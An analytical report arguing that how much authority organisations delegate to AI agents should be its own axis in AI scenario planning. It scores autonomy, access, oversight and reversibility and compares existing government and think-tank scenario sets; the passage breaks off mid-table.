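# Depth of Delegation to AI Agents as a Dimension of AI Futures Scenarios

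## Scenario axes, AI capability and delegation

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools to carry out a task. It can send an email or move money, whereas a chatbot would only answer questions about doing so. Companies, armed forces and public offices differ widely in how much they let an agent do before a person checks its work. Depth of delegation describes this difference across a whole organisation or society. It covers how many functions agents work in, how far they may proceed alone, which accounts and legal powers they may use, and whether the people who check them would catch a mistake.

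Planners usually arrange AI scenarios by how capable the systems become rather than by how deeply people delegate to them. Whether depth of delegation should have its own scale depends on what the scenarios are for.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast attaches a date or a probability to an outcome. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers put even odds on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047; respondents to a similar survey a year earlier had said 2060. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review such estimates in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked. They advise planners to use the estimates to structure scenarios rather than build a strategy around one date. They compare the problem to defence planning, where staff prepare for plausible, serious contingencies without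 first agreeing on the odds.

A scenario describes one possible future, and a scenario set is a group of scenarios chosen because they differ. A ministry can stress-test a policy by asking how it would fare in each scenario and reworking the parts that fail. It can also backcast, which means choosing the future it prefers and working back to the steps that lead there. Neither exercise needs probabilities, and the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives none. It also leaves out any response by the UK government, because a ministry can't test a policy against a future that already includes that policy.

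*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science's handbook for officials, distinguishes scenarios from forecasts by what each method holds fixed. A forecasting model extends past trends, and its user can vary an assumption such as GDP growth to get high and low cases. The relationships inside the model stay the same, though in reality they change over a long enough period. Scenario writers let them change. The handbook therefore recommends looking at least five years ahead, and generally ten to twenty. The office's own AI scenarios, published in June 2026, look to 2030, with brief notes on 2040. That is a shorter horizon than the handbook recommends, presumably because few people would trust a detailed picture of AI in the 2040s.

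A scenario set can fail by leaving out a combination of circumstances. No one tests policies against the missing combination, and no one notices the gap until that combination occurs, whereas anyone can see when a forecast was wrong. The choice of which combinations to include therefore matters a great deal.

### From uncertainties to a grid

Scenario planners begin with a long list of drivers, which are trends that could affect the issue, and rank each one by importance and uncertainty. Important drivers with unknown outcomes are called critical uncertainties, while those whose outcomes are already clear are called predetermined elements and go into every scenario. The ranking is a judgement that depends on the question. For example, when the UK health department adapted the government's AI scenarios, it took high AI capability as given and varied how the health system would deploy and govern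 AI.

An axis is a critical uncertainty drawn as a scale between two plausible extremes. The extremes need not be good and bad, and they are relative to the period under study. For example, in the Government Office for Science scenarios, the lowest capability score for 2030 still means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

The most common way to turn axes into scenarios is the two-by-two grid, which crosses two axes so that each quadrant pairs one end of the first with one end of the second. In the workshop format in the Government Office for Science handbook, participants start from ten or more critical uncertainties, cluster them into two groups, and choose an axis for each group. They then describe work, politics and daily life in every quadrant. They name the quadrants last, avoiding names that reveal which one they prefer.

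The handbook requires the two axes to be independent, which matters a good deal for AI. If a society's position on one axis determined its position on the other, two of the quadrants would be empty and the second axis would add no information. But the method does not require strict statistical independence. Two factors that tend to rise together can still make a useful grid, as long as all four combinations are possible.

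Two axes leave out many factors, and morphological analysis is the standard way to include more. The analyst lists the factors, gives each one two or more possible end states, and compares each state with every state of the other factors. The analyst then discards every scenario containing a pair of states that could not occur together. The number of combinations grows quickly, since *n* factors with two states each give 2ⁿ. The UK team used five factors for its 2023 scenarios, which gave 32 combinations. Pairwise comparison cut these to 13, and experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

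With five two-state factors, ruling out one pair of states removes 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors can still vary in 2³ ways. The analyst should therefore be sure that the two states cannot coexist before excluding a pair. For example, a universally obeyed law requiring a person to make every payment is incompatible with software that makes payments unsupervised, so that pair should be removed. A pair that is merely unwise should stay, because organisations do make unwise choices and scenarios that left them out would be a poor test of a policy.

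### One agent, three permissions

Suppose a company receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month and buys an agent to handle them. The agent reads each invoice, matches it against the purchase order and the delivery record, and prepares the payment. Before using it, the company runs it on 1,000 old invoices for which the accounts team knows the right answer, and it gets 970 right. (The figures are invented.)

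Capability is what a system can do when someone tests it or tries it out, regardless of what it has permission to do. For this agent and this function, 97 per cent is a fair summary of capability. The company can use the agent in several ways. The agent can draft payments for a clerk to check against the paperwork and send from a bank account the agent cannot access. It can hold the bank credentials but need a clerk's approval before each payment. Or it can pay unsupervised, and the company can look at the statement at the end of the month.

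The software and its test score are the same throughout, and so is adoption, which is how many people or organisations use AI at all. A statistician who asks this company whether it uses AI will hear "yes" in every case. The Government Office for Science reports that about one in four UK firms used AI as of 2026, and a firm whose agent drafts and a firm whose agent pays count equally towards that figure. Sarma and colleagues offer a finer division between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products and workflows, and when society begins to change measurably. This division clears up a common confusion about AI timelines, but the invoice agent would count as deployed under all of the company's options.

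The change is in delegation, which means handing a task or decision to a system together with some authority to carry it out. Recent definitions all include authority. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents goes wrong, defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task on a user's behalf. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind consider human as well as AI delegates, and they include responsibility and accountability in what the delegator transfers. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, separates accountability from authority. A human owner stays answerable for the agent, while delegation gives the agent a temporary right to act. This last account fits the invoice agent best. If the agent uses its authority to pay a fraudulent bill, the company still bears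 the loss and the finance director still has to explain it.

An owner can also give an agent limited authority. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, an owner lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission lapses. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) starts from contract law, where delegation means passing one's contractual duties to another party. It lists other limits that an access-control system could enforce, such as conditions on use and a rule that several people must approve. Its "depth-bounded" delegation caps how many times authority may pass from one agent to the next, which is a narrower sense of depth than the one that matters for scenarios. The company could combine such limits. Its agent might pay known suppliers up to £500 without approval until the end of the quarter, and need two managers' approval for payments above £20,000. There are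 therefore many levels of delegation between drafting, paying after approval and paying unsupervised.

The step from drafting to paying is larger than it looks, because a clerk can delete a bad draft, but recovering money that has left the account takes work and may fail. Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as one of the main features of a delegated task and want stricter controls on actions that cannot be undone.

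They also list autonomy and monitoring as separate aspects of delegation, and payment after approval illustrates why. At the tested error rate, about 30 of the month's 1,000 payments will be wrong. A clerk who opens the paperwork might catch 25 of them. A clerk who approves payments in batches of fifty on a Friday afternoon might catch two, and 28 wrong payments would go out, nearly as many as if nobody had checked. The company's records would show human approval for all 28. Effective oversight means checking that would detect and stop a wrong action, and nominal sign-off can exist without it.

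### The four cells

Crossing capability with depth of delegation gives the basic grid, shown here with the invoice agent in each cell.

| | Shallow delegation | Deep delegation |
|---|---|---|
| **Highly capable systems** | *Capable systems, adopted slowly.* The agent errs once in 100,000 invoices and still only drafts. | *Capable systems in charge.* The same agent pays every invoice and nobody reviews it. |
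| **Moderately capable systems** | *Modest tools, closely held.* The agent errs on three invoices in 100, and a clerk checks each draft. | *Moderately capable systems with wide authority.* The agent that errs on three in 100 pays them all. |

"Adopted slowly" can mean that few organisations use agents, or that nearly all use them but let them do little. An analyst with only adoption figures would recognise the shallow delegation in the first case, but could easily mistake the second for a society that had delegated a great deal to agents.

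If scenario writers assume that delegation follows capability, so that people hand over much when systems are good and little when they are not, the top-left and bottom-right cells disappear. No scenario then has capable systems that are adopted slowly, or moderately capable ones with wide authority. The remaining cells form a diagonal from modest tools to capable systems in charge. In a morphological analysis with five two-state factors, the same assumption rules out two pairs of states and cuts the combinations from 32 to 16, the number that four factors would have produced. The writers have dropped a critical uncertainty, possibly without having decided to.

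There is a decent argument for assuming that higher capability leads to higher adoption. The Government Office for Science generally assumes this because more reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust, though it concedes that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could break the link. An essay on AI and jobs from the technology publisher O'Reilly states plainly that capability is not adoption, but then combines the two into one axis for the size of AI's impact. This leaves the other axis free to cover what firms use AI to achieve, and combining them is reasonable for that purpose.

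But the argument shows only that capability and delegation tend to rise together. High capability with little delegation and low capability with extensive delegation are still coherent scenarios, since a cautious finance director and a careless one can buy the same agent and delegate different amounts to it. A planner who merges the axes will not test policies against either scenario, though the two call for nearly opposite precautions. If capable systems go unused or only write drafts, a government would want to know which barriers are worth removing, whereas if mediocre systems hold bank credentials, it would want to know who can stop them.

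### What "moderately capable" refers to

A moderately capable system handles most routine cases of a given function but errs often enough that a careful operator would check its consequential outputs. Whether a system fits this definition depends on the function. An agent that misfiles three invoices in 100 is good enough for filing, since somebody will eventually find the misplaced documents, but an agent with the same error rate and access to the bank account needs supervision.

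AI skill varies across functions as well as stakes. Sarma and colleagues and the Government Office for Science both use "jagged" to describe how AI systems excel in some domains and fail in neighbouring ones. A frontier model of 2026, one of the most advanced then available, could plausibly be expert at writing software and unreliable at judging disability benefit claims. Part of the reason is that a computer can run a program and check whether it works, so training on code gives developers plentiful and trustworthy feedback. A judgement about whether a claimant's back pain rules out office work can't be checked against a known correct answer, and the claimant's file is usually incomplete.

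Headline measures of capability transfer poorly to other domains for the same reason. The Government Office for Science cites figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, indicating that by February 2026 frontier models could complete software tasks about 12 hours long with around 50 per cent success. The office warns that this does not imply equal autonomy in other domains. A 50 per cent success rate is useful to a programmer, who can run the tests and try again, but it would be unacceptable in any accounts department.

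Frontier models are only part of the AI in use. Organisations also run older or cheaper general models, and narrow systems that do one job. In the Government Office for Science scenarios, the capability axis tracks the most capable general-purpose systems, while the adoption axis covers the whole range, so high scores on the two axes may describe different software. The capability axis has to measure the system that holds the authority if the grid is to show moderately capable systems with wide authority. One country can then occupy several cells in the same year. For example, its software firms may review every line that an excellent model writes, while a town council's finance office lets a cheap model from three years earlier pay the bills.

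## How depth of delegation can be defined and scored

To place a council or a country on the delegation axis, an analyst has to measure how much it has delegated to AI agents. Depth of delegation has several components, and an organisation can change one without changing the others.

### The components

Breadth is the share of functions in which agents do any of the work. A company with an invoice agent would increase its breadth by adding agents for payroll and expenses, even if they only wrote drafts. Autonomy granted is how far an agent may proceed without a person. Access covers the accounts, money, data, equipment and legal powers that the agent may use. An agent that needs approval for every payment has little autonomy, but if it holds the password to the company's main account, it has a great deal of access, which matters if a fault or a fraudster gets past the approval step. Effective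 oversight depends as much on the clerk who approves the payments as on the software.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents on efficacy, which is close to access. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change within its environment with the type of environment, which may be simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that a person has to act on the agent's output. Scores run from E.0, for any agent that only observes, to E.5, for one with comprehensive control over a physical environment. A bank payment is hard to place on this grid because no person stands between the agent and the payment, so the environment isn't mediated, but nothing physical moves either. Efficacy also includes the agent's skill, whereas access depends only on what the owner has handed over. For money and legal powers, a list of what the agent can open,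 spend or sign would be more informative than a score.

The fifth component is reversibility, meaning how fast people could take the work back. Tomašev and colleagues use the word for a different property, whether someone can undo the effects of a task. A share-dealing agent makes trades that nobody can cancel, yet the firm could return the trading to its staff the same afternoon. A person could undo in seconds anything that a filing agent does, but if the agent has run the archive for ten years and the archivists have left, the organisation may need months to manage without it. An organisation can measure how quickly it could take work back by running a drill with the agents switched off and timing how long people need to restore normal service.

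### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most usable scale of the autonomy granted to an agent. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and grades it by the role that remains for the user. In the paper's running example, a user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. The request, model, tools and computer stay the same across levels, and only the user's role changes.

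At level 1 the user is an operator, who does the research while the agent suggests search terms, summarises pages on request and completes lines of code. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides up the work, perhaps giving the agent the reading and keeping the data analysis. The user can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who can comment on the work, pause it and request changes, but may be unable to edit it or take over. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck or needs consent for an action, such as logging in to a database. At level 5 the user is an observer, with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

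Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. Developers can require a capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a less capable one run alone on simple, well-defined tasks. The second example is less extreme than a mediocre system with wide authority, but the same principle applies, and the four-cell grid depends on it.

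They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, an agent's tools limit its agency. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. This is roughly the distinction between access and autonomy granted, although access also includes things that aren't tools, such as a spending limit or the legal power to refuse a benefit claim.

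The approver level (level 4) covers a wide range of arrangements. The company's clerk sees 1,000 requests a month if it requires consent for every payment, but she may see ten if it requires consent only for payments above £20,000. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions at this level. They also note that a safety framework might rate an agent that can earn money unaided as riskier than one that fails without approval, even though the risks are much the same if the user only has to click "yes".

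Their proposed test of autonomy reintroduces capability, because better agents generally need less help. A tester runs the agent on a set of tasks without any help, and an agent that reaches a chosen success rate counts as level 5. Otherwise the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the target. The amount of help it needed determines its level. The invoice agent gets 97 per cent right by itself, so it would be level 5 with a target of 95 per cent and some lower level with a target of 99. Both results would be the same even if the company only ever let it draft. The test may be useful for the certificates Feng and colleagues have in mind, in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, but it can't show how much a particular organisation has delegated.

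### Whether autonomy depends on capability

Researchers disagree about how closely autonomy follows capability, partly because they use "autonomy" to mean both what a system can do alone and what its owner lets it do alone.

An early autonomy scale for current AI systems appeared in *Levels of AGI* (2023), in which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded progress towards artificial general intelligence. In the summary given by Lassiter and Bent in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the AI rises from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. (Here "consultant" describes the AI, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for the user.) Morris and colleagues held that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy available, but designers may still choose lower ones. Lassiter and Bent stress the first point, that autonomy rises with capability. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) describes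 the levels as human deployment choices, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, treats them as a dimension separate from the capability rating. These readings are compatible if capability limits how much autonomy would work well and people choose a level within that limit, though a careless owner can exceed it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. Their levels run from A.0, a system that acts only as its owner dictates, to A.5, one that can perform every task without oversight. Most of the levels describe what the system "can" do. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets A.3 partly because it can choose and play its moves without human help. An invoice agent that is able to make payments alone but is allowed only to draft them might therefore score high or low,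 depending on whether the assessor reads "can" as ability or permission.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade agents by how much of the program's flow the model controls. The scale runs from models whose output has no effect on what the program does next to models that write and run new code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users cede more control. The scale describes the software but gives little information about the agent's authority in an office. The invoice agent would get the same grade whether the last step in its loop saves a draft or sends the money.

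*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil (2026), goes furthest in keeping the two apart. It uses one five-level scale for what a system is technically capable of (C1 to C5) and another for the autonomy the company allows it (A1 to A5). At A2 the agent only advises. At A3 it acts, but people approve its actions, can reverse them or can otherwise limit the damage. At A4 people set goals and limits in advance and no longer supervise the steps, and at A5 they set only policies.

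Zheng and colleagues apply the scales to two of the company's own systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They rate it C4 but allow it only A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers with some 20,000 field reports a year. They rate it C3 but limit it to A2, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. Two systems described by their own developers are weak evidence about companies in general, but in both cases the company grants less autonomy than it thinks the technology could support.

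The framework is less helpful with the opposite case, a moderately capable system with wide authority. Zheng and colleagues cap autonomy at each capability level, with C1 systems limited to A1, C2 systems to A2 and so on. The invoice agent completes tasks that people define, which makes it about C3, so it could have at most A3. A town council that lets it pay bills unsupervised has given it A4, a combination missing from their table. Elsewhere they write that a less capable system might get greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The cap is a sensible rule for a company, but an analyst who used it to describe the world would exclude that case from the start.

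The capability levels also don't account for error rates, because they grade the kind of work a system can do. An agent that plans elaborate projects and gets three in 100 wrong could hold A4 authority without exceeding the cap, unless the company refused it in its separate risk review.

| Scale | What rises from level to level | Relation to capability |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role, from tool to agent | Capability makes levels available and people choose among them |
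| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Tasks the system can do without its owner | Ability and permission share one scale |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control over the program | Depends on how developers build the software |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's distance from the work | Separate in the definition, mixed in the proposed test |
| Zheng and colleagues | Autonomy the organisation allows | Separate scales, with a cap set by capability |

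A scale for scoring delegation should describe permissions and have no upper limit. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a simple one from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, with four levels: the system only recommends, acts after a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement. Someone with no technical knowledge could apply it to every function in a council by looking at the procedures.

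### Formal and real authority

Written procedures record who has the right to decide, but someone else's judgement may settle the matter. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority".

In their model, a boss and a subordinate look for a good project among several. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise their own probability with more effort. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If she doesn't, she accepts the subordinate's suggestion, because some projects are disastrous and her interests overlap with his enough that his suggestion is better than a blind guess. The subordinate therefore decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*,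 even though the boss could overrule him every time.

The invoice agent always produces a proposal, so *e* is in effect 1 and the agent's real authority is 1 − *E*. If the clerk opens the paperwork for 50 of the month's 1,000 payments, *E* is 0.05 and the agent decides the other 95 per cent, although its formal authority is still zero.

An agent's real authority can also grow without anyone changing a rule. Aghion and Tirole showed that a boss with more subordinates tends to lose real authority to them because she has less attention for each. Suppose checking a payment takes three minutes. One clerk can check 1,000 payments a month in 50 hours. If the company grows and the agent handles 10,000, checking them all would take 500 hours, so a clerk with 150 hours available could check at most 30% of them. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the same issue as span of control, a term from management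 research for how many workers one manager can direct. They ask how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, and they expect the answer to vary by task.

In their 1997 model, Aghion and Tirole found that a boss may benefit from handing over authority, because subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when she is unlikely to overrule them. This effect does not carry over to software. An invoice agent won't read more carefully when its clerk stops checking its work, so only the clerk's saved time and the agent's accuracy can justify leaving it unchecked.

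### Overrides and planted errors

How often the clerk overrules the agent is not a reliable measure of whether she has real authority. Suppose two offices each process 1,000 payments a month, and the clerk in each rejects two, an override rate of 0.2 per cent. In one office, the agent might make only two mistakes, and a careful clerk catches both. In the other, the agent might make 30, and the clerk, who approves payments in batches, catches only two.

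If ε is the agent's error rate, *s* the share of errors that the clerk catches and *f* the share of correct payments she rejects by mistake, the override rate is

*r* = ε*s* + (1 − ε)*f*.

Even when *f* is zero, a low *r* could result from a low ε, which is good, or a low *s*, which is bad, and the manager can't tell which from *r* alone.

A broader count of human involvement can be even more misleading. Lassiter and Bent's safety metrics for agents include "human intervention rate", which they define as how often a supervisor has to step in through manual approval, rollback or another correction. Because approvals count, the clerk who approves 1,000 payments in batches has an intervention rate of 100 per cent. None of the safety metrics they list measures how many of the agent's errors a supervisor catches.

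Planted errors would directly measure *s*, the share of faulty invoices the clerk stops. The manager mixes, say, 50 invoices with known faults into the month's queue without telling the clerk which they are, and a later check holds back any that she approves. If she stops 49, *s* is about 98 per cent, and the agent's own error rate is close to the observed 0.2 per cent. If she stops three, *s* is 6 per cent, and dividing 0.2 by 0.06 gives an error rate of about 3 per cent. With only three catches, the true *s* could plausibly lie between 1 and 17 per cent, but 50 planted errors are easily enough to distinguish these two offices.

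The result is more reliable when the planted faults resemble the agent's real mistakes. A clerk will spot a £4 million invoice for window cleaning, but the agent's real mistakes may look like ordinary invoices with a plausible but wrong account number. Copying the agent's past errors would make the test fairer, though it would leave out errors that nobody found. Planting 50 faults among 1,000 payments also makes errors more common than usual, and a clerk who keeps finding them may become more watchful. Airport security has long accepted, and even welcomed, this side effect when software inserts images of fake weapons into the X-ray scans that staff inspect.

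Some judgements, such as whether back pain rules out office work, have no agreed right answer, so a manager can't plant an obvious error in them. The manager could still plant benefit files with a missing document or a misread date. That would show whether caseworkers open the files, but not whether their judgement adds anything once they do.

### An index and what it hides

Analysts who want a single score can give each function an autonomy value from 0 (no agent acts) to 1 (agents act with no human involvement) and take a weighted average:

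*D* = Σ *wᵢaᵢ*,

where *aᵢ* is the autonomy granted in function *i* and the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1.

Two countries can delegate in different ways and have the same *D*. In one, agents work in every function with an autonomy of 0.3. They prepare letters, budgets and case files, and staff make the decisions. In the other, agents have full autonomy in 30 per cent of functions by weight and no role in the rest. *D* is 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.3 for the first country and 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 for the second.

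The two countries face very different risks. If a model that both use develops a fault, staff throughout the first country receive bad drafts, but they still do the job and have a chance to notice the errors. In the second, the fault produces wrong actions at once, with nobody watching, but 70 per cent of functions carry on as before. If the supplier withdraws the model, all work slows down in the first country, while some services in the second stop altogether. The first government should worry about whether its staff still read what they sign, and the second about whether it still has anyone who could take over the work.

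The average also does not show how unevenly autonomy is spread. The weighted variance of autonomy is zero in the first country and 0.21 in the second, the highest possible for an average of 0.3. Reporting the variance would separate these two cases, but it would not show which functions each country had delegated to agents, and it matters whether they were parking permits or child protection.

The weights can change the result as much as the facts do. Paying suppliers might take 2 per cent of a council's staff hours, so full autonomy there would add 0.02 to an index weighted by hours. If the index were weighted by the money each function handles, the same decision could add several times as much. Either weighting can be reasonable, since staff hours matter for a study of jobs and money matters for a study of fraud.

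Turning levels into numbers is also difficult because the OECD's levels are ordered but the distances between them are undefined. Suppose a person must approve every action in every function in one country, while in another, agents run a third of functions alone and only make recommendations elsewhere. If recommendations count as 0 and full autonomy as 1, the second country scores 0.33. The first country's score is whatever value is assigned to action after approval, so it has delegated less than the second if that value is 0.2 and more if it is 0.5.

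The right value for approval depends on whether the people approving would catch a mistake. One adjustment is to credit human control only to the extent that the checks work, which gives

*a*′ = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*),

where *s* is the share of errors that people catch. Suppose that payment after approval starts at 0.3. With the clerk who catches 25 errors in 30, *a*′ is 0.42. With the one who catches two it is 0.95, close to full autonomy. The formula is only one possible choice, but the gap is large enough that an index built from written procedures alone could place a whole country at the wrong end of the axis.

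Some existing frameworks already report the components separately. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which grades research systems by how much people intervene in the scientific process, requires autonomy to be reported separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, significance and risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system an "agentic profile" of four scores, which can distinguish systems that have the same level of autonomy. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic that could operate a computer, both get A.3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo gets only E.1 for efficacy, because it can affect nothing except a game of Go, while Claude gets E.3.

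A profile of the two countries might look like this. The first two rows follow from the example, and the rest are invented.

| Component | Agents everywhere, autonomy 0.3 | Agents in 30% of functions, autonomy 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 100% of functions | 30% of functions |
| Autonomy where agents work | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Access | Can read files and write drafts | Can pay, sign and send |
| Effective oversight | Staff catch 80% of planted errors | Nobody checks |
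| Reversibility | Two weeks to restore normal service | Nine months |

A profile describes depth of delegation better than a single number does. The number is still useful for tracking one organisation over time, provided that the functions, weights and scoring rules stay fixed and the profile appears beside it. Scenario writers who need an axis can write a full profile for each end, so that "deep delegation" refers to a specific situation and not just a high value of *D*.

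## How existing scenario sets treat capability and delegation

Governments, regulators and researchers have published several sets of AI scenarios since 2022. The five compared here all vary capability in some form, but none gives delegation its own axis. Most do cover delegation, but they treat it as a consequence of capability or include it in another axis.

### Delegation as a consequence of capability

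*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios for policymakers. It sorts them by how fast AI progresses and whether a single developer dominates or several compete. AI might automate its own research and improve quickly, or it might reach a plateau. Each scenario has two endings.

These two variables simplify a longer list. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and cut them to nine, including whether agents can reliably do routine office tasks, whether AI can make AI research three times faster, and whether the major powers sign a binding safety agreement. Each factor is a yes-or-no question, so the nine give 512 combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

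The Centre cut its list from 25 factors to nine, requiring each to matter to decisions and be as causally independent of the others as possible. It classed "quick AI uptake", which meant more than a billion people using AI every week, as "downstream" and dropped it because the number of users depends heavily on how capable the systems are, who develops them, whether their safeguards work and how fiercely developers compete. It also dropped job loss because that depends largely on how autonomous the systems are.

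This is a serious published argument for leaving out adoption, and it would also exclude delegation. If other factors determine how many people use AI, listing adoption separately adds combinations but no information. Little was lost by dropping this particular measure, because a count of weekly users doesn't measure how much authority people give AI. It would also distinguish few plausible futures, since most would now reach a billion weekly users. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million by October 2025, according to the Government Office for Science.

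The argument works less well for delegation. In Plateau, the Centre's slowest scenario, businesses take years to build AI into complex processes because they have to customise it, review its security and train their staff. None of these delays is among the four things on which uptake supposedly depends, and all of them would delay even an excellent agent. The Centre nevertheless lists them as assumptions of the scenario in which capability stalls. In Big AI, agents are much better, but people keep supervising them because they aren't perfectly reliable. The human role again follows from what the systems can do. Nothing in the technology would prevent a firm from ending supervision of the same agents to save money, but doing so would contradict the scenario's assumption.

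One of the Centre's reasons for discarding combinations has the same weakness. It removed the futures in which AI cannot greatly speed up AI research and nobody has found a dependable method of alignment (getting AI systems to share their developers' goals). These made up 128 of the 512 combinations. The Centre reasoned that systems in such futures are less likely to become highly capable, so misaligned ones would be less dangerous. That is fair for the alignment problem it had in mind, which concerns systems too advanced for people to give them accurate feedback, but it holds more generally only if weaker systems have the same authority as stronger ones. For example, a weak agent with access to a council's bank account can do more damage than a stronger one that only writes drafts.

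*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, orders its four scenarios entirely by capability. Progress stalls at roughly the 2025 level, slows, continues or accelerates, and the paper concludes that the available evidence does not rule out any of these. It describes each scenario with nine scales, such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation, on which level 5 equals human performance. The best systems of late 2024 reached level 2 or 3 on every scale.

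They also describe what people do in each scenario, and people do less as capability rises.

| Scenario | What people still do |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Write detailed prompts, supply context and review the work |
| Progress slows | Set clearly scoped tasks, give guidance and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | Set a direction and limits, then leave the system to work within them |
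| Progress accelerates | Collaborate where necessary, while systems pursue and revise broad goals |

The right-hand column shows how much help the systems need, but people could give them more or less. A "progress slows" system has wide authority despite its moderate capability if its owner doesn't bother to review important decisions. If the owner of a "progress continues" system insists on approving every step, a capable system does very little alone. Hobbs and colleagues include eight variations on their scenarios, among them AI without a good memory and AI that works only in digital settings, but these all change the capability scores, not what people permit.

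*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* treats the spread of AI, where it discusses it, as an influence on progress. If businesses profit from AI, investors will pay for larger models, and if they don't, investment may dry up. Adoption can therefore drive capability, as well as the reverse. Leaving out delegation also suits the paper's purpose, because the OECD offers the paper as a baseline from which others can analyse the effects of AI. But readers may mistake the human roles in the table for a prediction of what organisations will do.

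A much larger framework also leaves delegation out. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, described the future of AI with 14 dimensions and asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of each dimension's possible states. Six dimensions concern the technology: capability, diffusion, speed of transition, technical paradigm, possible accelerants and timeline. Three cover race dynamics and types of risk. The other five concern control and include technical safety, international governance and corporate safety standards. With three or four states per dimension, the framework allows about 15 million combinations.

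Kilian and colleagues' framework separates capability from diffusion, so it can describe a capable technology that spreads slowly. But diffusion usually means how far a technology has spread, which is closer to adoption than to delegation, and no other dimension covers the authority that organisations hand over. This omission is odd, because Kilian and colleagues start from concerns about how far organisations will integrate opaque AI decisions and how well they will oversee them. They clearly did not leave delegation out to keep the framework small.

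### Delegation inside the adoption axis

The Government Office for Science comes closest to treating delegation as an uncertainty. Its 2026 set has six axes, each scored from 1 to 5: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. "Access and autonomy granted to AI systems" is one of five items under adoption, alongside consumer use, business use, effects on society and public opinion. The office calls it a key uncertainty.

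It supports this with work by the UK's AI Security Institute, which studied more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI models to outside tools and graded each one by how much it let a model do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces for finance increasingly let agents transfer assets and make trades as well as read and analyse data. The grades are based on the tools provided, so they show what agents had access to but not whether a person had to approve each transfer.

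The adoption axis combines this item with breadth. At the low end, people use AI mainly for certain tasks and sectors and tightly constrain its autonomy. At the high end, AI is part of business and daily life everywhere and has significant access and autonomy. As with a single index of delegation, a country where agents write drafts in every office and a country where a few industries let agents run unsupervised could both reasonably score 3.

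The table gives the office's scores with its descriptions of how many firms have integrated AI and what people do.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Firms using AI | People's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | A small proportion | Often grant limited access and autonomy; check in periodically |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | A sizeable minority | Often grant significant access and autonomy; check in periodically |
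| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | Around half | Stay "in the loop" for most tasks and limit access and autonomy |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | The majority | "Out of the loop" for most cognitive tasks; approve high-level strategy |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | Most | "Out of the loop" for most cognitive tasks; sign off strategy nominally |

The correlation between the capability and adoption scores is about 0.67, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The office assigned the scores to fit its stories rather than measuring anything, so the correlation reflects a design choice and is not evidence that more capable AI spreads faster in the real world. For example, the scenario most like Transformation Economy scored 3 for adoption in the previous edition. The office raised the score to 5 because AI could not displace so many workers unless far more firms adopted it.

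Grouping the scores into low, middle and high shows which combinations are missing.

| | Adoption 1–2 | Adoption 3 | Adoption 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
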